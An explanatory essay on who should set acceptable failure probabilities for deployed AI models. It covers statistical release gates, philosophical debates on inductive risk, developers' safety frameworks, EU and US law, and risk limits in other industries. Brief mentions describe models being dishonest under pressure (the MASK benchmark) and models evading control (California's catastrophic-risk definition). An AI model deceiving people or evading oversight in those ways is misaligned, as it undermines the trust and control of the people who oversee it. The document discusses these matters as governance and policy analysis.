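# Who should set the acceptable failure probability for a deployed AI model

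## What an acceptable failure probability is

An acceptable failure probability is the highest rate of a defined failure at which a developer may release an AI model or keep it in use. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites both figures in asking what a limit for AI might look like. It also points out that a company releasing a model necessarily accepts some level of risk. A model has a failure rate, and its users are exposed to it, even if nobody sets a limit.

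The symbol for the limit is δ (delta). It is a narrower thing than what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold, which states both the probability and the severity of a harm. An acceptable failure probability takes one kind of failure as given, and with it roughly how bad the harm is, and limits only how often that failure may happen. (Capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, serve as a stand-in where nobody can estimate the risk itself with much confidence.)

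### An example: ten million health conversations a day

Suppose an AI assistant holds 10 million conversations about health every day, and a failure is advice that leads a user to delay urgent care. The current model fails once in 10,000 conversations, and the proposed limit is once in 100,000. Multiplying the number of conversations by the probability of failure in each gives an expected total of about 1,000 failures a day for the current model and about 100 for a model at the limit. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same conversion to turn test results into incidents.

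The numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. More than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI report described in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a dedicated health feature to US users (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluated OpenAI's health tool on 60 clinician-written cases under 16 sets of conditions. The tool rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. For instance, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to get checked within 24 to 48 hours when they needed emergency care. Newer models did better in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which compared ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and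 Grok 4.1 on respiratory questions. These models underrated the urgency of 4.7% to 13.3% of all questions and 8% to 22% of the high-risk ones.

None of these percentages is a failure rate per conversation, because most people who ask about their health are not in an emergency. If one conversation in a thousand concerned an emergency, a model that mishandled 10% of emergencies would fail in 0.01% of conversations, or one in 10,000, the same rate as the invented model.

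A failure rate's exposure is the unit it is counted over, such as a conversation, an hour of operation, a mile or a year. Changing the exposure changes how a limit looks. At one failure in 100,000 conversations, which sounds remote, a person who uses the assistant once a day would face about a 1 in 270 chance of a failure over a year, and a service handling 10 million conversations a day would produce about 36,500 failures in that time. If use doubled, the number of failures would double too, even though the rate per conversation stayed the same. Someone who cares mainly about total harm may therefore want a limit on failures per year.

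The definition of failure matters just as much. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports failure rates for the same models under several definitions, using 9,000 responses per model. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its responses. Gemma produced essentially none, but it failed to refuse at a much higher rate, 14.14%. How the models compared therefore depended on whether failure meant producing gibberish or failing to refuse.

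### The gate as a hypothesis test

A gate is a test or review that a model must pass before release. Suppose the developer of the health assistant submits a successor model to a gate. Nobody knows the successor's true failure rate, so evaluators can only count failures in a sample of conversations, and that count can mislead them badly. A model that fails once in 10,000 conversations, ten times the proposed limit, will get through 1,000 test conversations without a failure about 90% of the time.

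Statisticians deal with this by starting from a null hypothesis, a claim they hold on to unless the results would be very unlikely if it were true. In a deployment decision, the null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is above the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models, certifying a model only if evaluators can reject that hypothesis. A model that has had too little testing therefore stays blocked, even if its true failure rate is below the limit.

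Such a gate gives a false pass when it lets through a model whose true failure rate is above the limit, and a false block when it stops one whose true failure rate is below the limit. The significance level, α (alpha), is the largest chance of a false pass that the test's design allows. At a significance level of 5%, a model above the limit passes at most one time in twenty. Power is the chance that a model below the limit passes, so the chance of a false block is one minus the power. Power is higher for better models, because a successor that fails once in a million conversations is much easier to tell apart from a bad one than a successor that fails once in 110,000.

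An upper confidence bound expresses the same information in terms of failure rates. It is the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level. Evaluators can apply the gate by computing the bound at 95% confidence and passing the model if the bound is below one in 100,000, which is equivalent to a test at the 5% significance level.

With a fixed amount of testing, the evaluators can make false passes rarer only by making false blocks more common. If they pass a successor that is no better than the current model, users suffer 900 more failures a day than the limit allows. If they block a successor that fails only once in 200,000 conversations, the current model stays in service and users suffer 950 more failures a day than they would have with the successor.

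### Why no test can supply the limit

All of these definitions take δ as given. Feng and colleagues call their tolerance "user-specified", and it enters the calculation before any data do. If the evaluators knew that the successor's failure rate was exactly three in 100,000, they would expect 300 cases of delayed care a day, but they still wouldn't know whether that was too many. That depends on how much good the assistant does, where its users would otherwise turn, and who comes to harm.

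One might hope to confine all the value judgements to the choice of δ, so that the testing is purely factual. Philosophers of science argued over a version of this idea in the 1950s.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make an ethical judgement when they accept or reject a hypothesis. No amount of evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we would want a lot of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, and rather less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner located this judgement in the choice of significance level. He quoted a statistics textbook's remark that the levels then in common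 use (5%, 1% and 0.3%) had become established "without any rigid theoretical justification". He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question in that form.

Strictly speaking, Rudner's argument is about α. Choosing δ is plainly a value judgement, since it sets how many cases of delayed care are tolerable. Rudner adds that evaluators who only ask whether the rate is below δ still make a value judgement when they choose α, which sets how sure they need to be.

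In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If accepting a hypothesis requires weighing the consequences of error, scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, and let the people who act on them decide. Suppose tests on a batch of polio vaccine give a certain probability that it is free of active virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a physician who wants to inoculate a child. If the scientist reports the probability rather than accepting or rejecting the hypothesis for both of them, each can apply their own standard.

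Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that to report that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that it is p, so accepting that hypothesis again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it, but he did not think they saved the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

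Even if Jeffrey's whole argument is correct, it does little to help the developer of the health assistant decide whether to release the successor. If the evaluators report a 90% probability that the successor is under the limit, the developer must still release it or hold it back. Jeffrey's own rule for such choices is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and take the action with the higher total. Under this rule, 90% is more than enough if a false pass and a false block are equally bad. If a false pass is twenty times as bad, the probability must be a little over 95%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, likewise treats what evidence to require from a safety test as a question for decision theory. Someone must still make the value judgement, but Jeffrey's reply moves it from the evaluator to whoever decides on release, which usefully makes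 it easier to see who is making it.

The vaccine example also relies on each user deciding separately, whereas releasing a model is one decision on behalf of everybody. A person who asks a model about chest pain does not get a failure probability to weigh against their own stakes; the developer or a regulator has already weighed it. Steele makes a related point in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She agrees that critics were right to fault the 1953 argument as it stood, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

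Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives what is probably the more damaging answer to Jeffrey, that scientists make value judgements long before they have a probability to report. "Inductive risk" is Carl Hempel's name for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and Douglas finds it at every stage of a study. Her main case is a 1978 experiment in which Dow Chemical toxicologists dosed rats with dioxin for two years. Pathologists re-examined the rat liver slides in 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists using a new classification meant to make things clearer could not agree, so they settled the matter by majority vote. Calling a doubtful slide harmless makes dioxin look safer and puts the public at risk if the call is wrong, while calling it malignant may burden industry with needless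 rules. The pathologists have to make this choice themselves because the regulator sees only the final count.

Some of the health assistant's conversations are also hard to grade. For example, a user mentions tightness in the chest after climbing stairs, and the assistant suggests seeing a doctor in the morning. A grader who doesn't count such conversations as failures lowers the measured failure rate and makes a false pass more likely. The probability that the evaluators report therefore reflects the grader's leniency.

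Douglas gives values a limited role. They bear on which errors to guard against, but wanting a model to be safe is not evidence that it is. She also accepts that values matter less as uncertainty shrinks. Clearer definitions and larger tests therefore leave evaluators with less to judge when they decide whether a model can be deployed, but don't help anyone choose the acceptable failure probability, δ.

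### Separating the limit from the check

Natan Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose to build the distinction into regulation by splitting certification into two stages. In Stage One, a competent authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs over which it applies, ε. This range covers the variations in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise that the system will encounter in use. In Stage Two, the developer checks the model against both using a statistical method. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and outside bodies can repeat the check. The model gets a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure rate does not exceed δ.

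They argue that engineering alone cannot determine δ or ε. They compare δ to a speed limit, which a society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen, because people also want to travel. Fixing the number publicly and in advance also prevents anyone from adjusting it after seeing the results, and lets anyone who repeats the test against the same δ and ε confirm or refute the certificate.

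The range of inputs deserves as much attention as the acceptable failure probability itself. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the tool's advice in borderline cases shifted markedly when family or friends played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7), mostly towards less urgent care. An authority that excluded such cases from the range of inputs could certify a lower failure rate than users would experience.

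The split is an improvement, but Stage Two still involves value judgements. Douglas's dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), describes the same division in the traditional picture of risk regulation, where experts estimate the risk and others negotiate what to do about it, and argues that the experts' work also involves values. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a certified model may still exceed δ, with a probability that regulators must accommodate, but the two parameters they let the authority set include neither the significance level nor the rules for grading doubtful conversations. An authority that wanted to keep the developer from making these value judgements would have to set those too.

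Levy and Perl deliberately leave open how the authority should arrive at δ. They call it a question of governance, ask for structured public deliberation, and require that the process be defensible to the people the system affects. In their case study of an automatic emergency braking system for cars, they borrow aviation's figure of one in a billion per hour without arguing that cars and aircraft should have the same figure. A health assistant has no obvious figure to borrow. Levy and Perl note that AI is moving into work such as acute clinical triage, where society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate and there is no historical accident record from which to derive one.

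## Who sets the limit today

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability. No authority does this for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Their developers decide how much risk is acceptable, usually without giving a probability. The laws that now apply to these developers mostly require them to write the decision down. Regulators have agreed on numbers for some narrower AI products, including an eye-screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018.

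### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Most thresholds in these frameworks are capability thresholds, and the company promises safeguards for when a model reaches each one.

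OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a typical threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits to not deploying such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

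This leaves the probability of harm unspecified. Suppose that 100 people a year try to make a weapon with the help of a model at the High level, that safeguards stop 99% of them, and that 5% of the rest succeed. (These numbers are invented.) We'd expect 0.05 successful attempts a year, or one every twenty years. If 1,000 people tried, we'd expect one every two years, even though the model was no more capable. A risk threshold would limit the expected number of successful attempts. With a capability threshold, someone at the company has to decide whether stopping 99% of attempts is enough.

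Developers have a reason to work this way. They can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but they have little data on how many people would attempt an attack. The drawback is that the value judgement about how much risk is acceptable is left implicit in words like "sufficiently".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (last updated July 8, 2026) has a similar threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers who reach this threshold make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on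 whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. They need approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

The equivalent threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) is a "critical capability level". A model reaches this level when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so the definition includes a probability, but the framework gives no figure for it. Google can release a model that has reached the level once "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable", where residual risk is the risk that remains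 after safeguards. The framework does not identify who sits on that body. Google DeepMind warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. The newer document sorts models into tiers of capability, and OpenAI will deploy a model only if the residual risk is "within acceptable levels". OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and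 a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI specifies how much harm it would count as severe, but not what probability of that harm it would accept. In the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its document for regulators uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

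### xAI's numerical limits

Elon Musk's company xAI published numbers for a while. Its draft framework of February 2025 had placeholders for its thresholds. One was "X% (e.g. 15%)", for a test of practical virology on which the average expert scored 22.1%.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained two limits that a model had to meet before deployment:

- It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
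- It had to be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

These come much closer to an acceptable failure probability than anything in the other three companies' frameworks. Each defines a failure, an exposure and a maximum rate. But the exposure is one benchmark question, which is quite different from the harm people worry about. Someone who wants a restricted answer can ask more than once. If a model answered 5% of the time and each attempt were independent, fourteen attempts would give a better than even chance of an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and some people are much better than others at getting round safeguards, so this is only a rough guide to what 1 in 20 means.

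The framework also gave no reason for choosing 1 in 20 or 1 in 2, and no sample size or confidence level. A model that answered 4 out of 100 restricted queries would have met the 1 in 20 limit as written, even though the 95% upper confidence bound on its answer rate would have been about 9%.

xAI made an exception to the second limit almost immediately. When it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, it stated that the MASK results did not "pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the limit had no exception for coding models. The post also called both limits near-meaningless, arguing that meeting them is little evidence of safety. That criticism of the numbers seems right to me, but people could catch xAI making an exception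 only because it had published a number.

xAI's December 2025 version kept both limits. xAI's framework of June 2026 has neither, and gives no reason for dropping them. Under the new text, xAI applies "acceptance criteria" to each risk with a margin of security, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Its sentences on residual risk are identical to ones that OpenAI had published a month earlier, including a promise to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework lists its tiers. xAI's does not list any.

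### How companies rewrite their own thresholds

Other developers have changed their commitments too. Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Under its new rule, it can release a model with High capability once it judges the safeguards sufficient. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the old rule also measured risk after safeguards, but the new rule sets no fixed level of risk that a model must stay under.

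Anthropic's change was larger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could become less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

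Smaller edits can matter too. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model. Eight days later, it activated that standard for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main threats didn't depend on such a theft.

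Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. One way a model can cross it is if AI progress runs at twice its previous rate, plausibly because of automation. In July, Anthropic specified that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that steady progress might continue rather than accelerate, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

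Some revisions make a framework stricter. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework added "tracked capability levels" to catch significant risks before they become severe, and raised the recommended security for models with dangerous misuse capabilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, identifies these as the two main changes.

Developers can be expected to revise their thresholds, since the early ones were guesses about models that did not yet exist. But a company under pressure to release a model can also change the rule that would block the release. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy. The company publishes a list of these changes, which lets outsiders see them but gives them no power to stop them.

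### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies lost many of their points on measures that at least one competitor had already committed to.

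One group of criteria concerns risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each company had stated a tolerance, consulted the public or regulators about it, and justified any departure from the norms of other industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

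Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for stating a tolerance explicitly. A company that doesn't state one still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine it. An explicit tolerance also makes it obvious when standards slip. The history of xAI's framework supports the second reason, because anyone can see that the framework no longer includes its limit of 1 in 20. If a company only promises to keep risk "acceptable", outsiders can't tell whether its idea of acceptable has shifted by a factor of ten.

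The assessment also covered who inside each company could resist a bad decision. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks left it unclear who had the final say or a veto.

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires. The assessors also acknowledge that scoring involved some subjective judgement. Neither point helps much in answering who sets the limit, because only the company can enforce a purely internal tolerance.

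### The EU's Code of Practice and Article 9

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria.

The Code lets each signatory define its own criteria for accepting a risk and does not set an acceptable failure probability. The criteria are normally measurable tiers of model capability, and a signatory may add estimates of the risk itself. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, justify that approach, and leave a safety margin. It may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. xAI's June 2026 framework, which dropped the company's numerical limits, closely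 follows the Code's vocabulary and cites the Code for it.

The developer chooses the acceptable failure probability, if there is one, and the AI Office can challenge it. Developers don't need the Office's approval before each release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers allow it to reject a developer's judgement, but the Code gives the Office no figure to compare that judgement with, so the Office would have to argue that the developer's justification was inadequate.

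For high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to reduce risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who judges, but the provider runs the risk management process and so makes the first judgement. The article also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. This comes close to legally requiring an acceptable failure probability to be chosen in advance, though the article doesn't give a number.

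Providers assess their own compliance for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. For others, including many medical devices, an independent body must assess the system before it goes on sale. National authorities can later order a provider to correct or withdraw a system that presents a risk.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, but they missed the original 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules beyond their August 2026 start date, partly because the standards weren't ready.

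Finished standards may not set a limit either. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. If the AI standards take the same approach, providers will still choose the limit themselves, but with a better procedure for choosing it.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

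California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state doesn't choose or approve those thresholds. Its attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

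California's law sets numerical thresholds for severity. In the definition that xAI reproduces, a catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. xAI's August 2025 framework had focused on events with more than 100 deaths, but its December version adopted California's definition, so legislation can evidently influence a developer's thresholds. The definition sets no numerical threshold for probability. It requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", and developers must decide what probability meets that standard.

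SB 53 may also discourage developers from publishing numerical limits. The attorney general can easily check whether a company has kept a promise to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, but not whether it has kept risk "acceptable." This may be why xAI dropped its limits six months after the law took effect, though the company was also adapting its framework to the EU's Code. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need the state's permission.

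New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. Its RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill gave no probability, so courts would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will set their own thresholds under it, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general will be able to seek penalties for violations.

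### IDx-DR: numbers agreed with a regulator

The FDA and the developer IDx agreed on performance targets for IDx-DR before its main trial. IDx-DR is an AI system that examines photographs of a patient's retinas for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. No clinician interprets the images. The system had to detect more than 85% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of people without it (its specificity).

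Each target implies an acceptable failure probability. The first allows the system to miss up to 15% of patients with more than mild disease, and the second allows it to refer up to 17.5% of the others unnecessarily. A missed patient may lose sight, while an unnecessary referral takes up an appointment, and the limit on misses is correspondingly a little stricter.

Michael Abràmoff, the founder of IDx, and his colleagues published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could analyse 819 of them. The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. Correcting for how the trial recruited patients changed these figures to 87.2% and 90.7%. The FDA authorised the system in April 2018.

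The estimated sensitivity was above the 85% target, but its 95% confidence interval ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could have been below the target. A rule that required the whole interval to be above 85% would have blocked the system.

The FDA had an easier job with IDx-DR than anyone regulating a frontier model. IDx-DR did one thing, specialists could establish whether each patient had the disease, and failures were common enough to count in a trial of 900 people. Regulators have none of these advantages when estimating the chance that a general-purpose model helps someone build a weapon, though they have them, at least roughly, for some other uses, such as deciding whether a symptom needs urgent care.

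IDx also had much less freedom than a frontier developer has today. It could propose a target and argue for it, but the FDA could refuse to authorise the system. IDx could not lower the 85% target on its own after learning that its system had missed 25 patients.

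## Choosing the number

Levy and Perl leave the choice of δ to a public process, but the people running it still have to choose a figure. Koessler and colleagues reviewed how regulators of other dangerous industries chose theirs. Some looked at the risks people already accept and a few weighed costs against benefits, but most appear to have copied a limit from another industry or country. The FDA has also tried asking patients what risk they would accept. These methods can give very different answers, and their answers mean little until someone has defined what the number measures.

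### What the number counts

How strict a risk limit is depends on which harms it covers, as the US rules for commercial rocket launches show. Until 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risk to the public from debris, toxic gas and the blast wave from an explosion. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with one limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, for all three combined. This raised the total allowed risk by only about a tenth, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million, even though the new limit is more than three times as high as each old one.

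The same arithmetic applies to the health assistant. If its developer applied the limit of 1 in 100,000 separately to delayed urgent care for heart attacks, for strokes and for everything else, it would allow three times as many failures as if it applied the limit to all three combined.

The FAA limits the expected number of members of the public whom a launch will kill or seriously injure, which is also not a probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring one person reaches the limit, and so does a 1 in 1 million chance of seriously injuring a hundred. Because a limit on the total does little to protect a particular person living under the flight path, the FAA separately limits the risk to any individual to 1 in 1 million (per mission for some vehicles, per hazard for others).

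Regulators often want both kinds of limit because total harm grows with use even when each person's risk stays the same, as with the health assistant. In an example from TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online textbook, a rare car fault kills on average 0.01 people a year if manufacturers sell 1,000 of the cars and 100 people a year if they sell 10 million.

Some regulators are stricter still about accidents that kill many people at once. The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS (2020), has updated the guide that nuclear plant operators and applicants must follow when analysing risks. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch criterion for large accidents is that the probability of killing 10 × N people must be no more than 10⁻⁵/N² a year. The limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each tenfold increase in deaths: 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for a hundred and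 1 in a billion for a thousand.

The Dutch rule divides by N², so at the limit, accidents with 1,000 deaths may cause only a hundredth as many expected deaths as accidents with ten. In effect, the Dutch treat a death in the larger accident as a hundred times worse. If the regulators cared only about the expected number of deaths, a tenfold increase in deaths would make the limit ten times stricter.

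*Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a comparison of rules for hazardous industrial sites, mentions that a very large accident can overwhelm the emergency services and a whole community's ability to recover, which is a reason to be stricter about such accidents. But it finds no specific argument for squaring the number of deaths, and suggests that extra strictness may be unnecessary up to about three to five deaths.

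It's unclear how such a rule would apply to the health assistant. Each failure harms one user, so it resembles a car crash. But every user talks to the same model, so a bad update could cause 900 extra failures on the same day. Someone would have to decide whether to count those as 900 small accidents or one large one, and under the Dutch rule that choice would change the limit enormously.

The period and area that a limit covers also matter. Koessler and colleagues suggest that limits for AI could cover 12 months, to fit the business cycle, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years and would then fall outside the limit. US nuclear regulators consider individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. A frontier model has users all over the world, so a limit for it may need to cover harm anywhere. The limit also needs a rule for which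 harms count as caused by the model. Koessler and colleagues' example would include harm by criminals who use a model, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to one.

### Inferring it from the risks people already run

Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed in 1969 to infer acceptable risk from historical data. *Social benefit versus technological risk* assumed that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. If so, accident statistics record the risks people accept. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated money value of the benefit for activities such as driving, flying, hunting and using electricity.

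Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher in activities they choose than in ones others impose on them. He also concluded that the acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk. He counted about four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt conventional power station, and that figure then served as a yardstick for nuclear plants.

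This approach is attractive because it uses what people do rather than what they tell a researcher. People who drive to work every day have some experience of what driving is worth to them. The approach also discourages a society from spending heavily to reduce one risk while ignoring a larger one.

People may have put up with a risk because they didn't know about it, couldn't afford to avoid it or had no say, so their tolerance doesn't show that the risk was acceptable. Starr himself warned that authorities and dogma can influence which risks the public accepts. Asbestos was widely used for decades, but few people would now conclude from this that its death toll was acceptable.

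*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US nuclear regulator, calls the search for historical precedents "bootstrapping". Its most basic objection is that a society has no single acceptable level of risk for an analyst to find, because people choose between alternatives and what they accept depends on their other options. Someone might accept a fairly dangerous road because it is the only way to the hospital, but refuse it once there is a safer one.

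Starr's factor of 1,000 is also hard to apply to AI. A person who dies in an attack that a model made easier didn't choose the risk. Someone who asks the health assistant about chest pain has chosen to use it, but probably doesn't know how often it fails. Classifying that user's risk as voluntary could relax the limit a thousandfold, based on a choice made without that information.

Starr also thought that people use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks. German railways have a limit based on a similar idea, which Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries*, set out in three steps:

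- Children aged 5 to 15 have the lowest death rate from natural causes, about 2 in 10,000 a year.
- A person is exposed to some 20 technical systems at once, so each system may add 5% of that rate.
- The result is 1 in 100,000 a year, or about one in a billion per hour.

The 20 systems are an assumption, so the result is less precise than it looks. If all of them used their full share, technology would double the death rate of the healthiest children. The starting figure is also uncertain. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria* describes the same 2 in 10,000 as deaths from work, machines, transport, sport and the like, rather than from natural causes. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* puts Denmark's lowest death rate from all causes, for girls aged 6 to 12, at slightly under 1 in 10,000. Using that figure would halve the railway limit.

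### Copying another industry

Aviation regulators reached almost the same limit, one in a billion per flight-hour, in a different way. The official guidance on certifying large aircraft (AMC 25.1309 in Europe) explains how. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one accident from system faults per 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the allowance equally between them, which gives one in a billion for each fault. The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary.

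So aviation's limit is based partly on a past accident rate and partly on the convenience of a round number. It applies to the chance that one particular fault brings down an aircraft full of people, whereas the railway limit applies to the chance that a given person dies in an hour.

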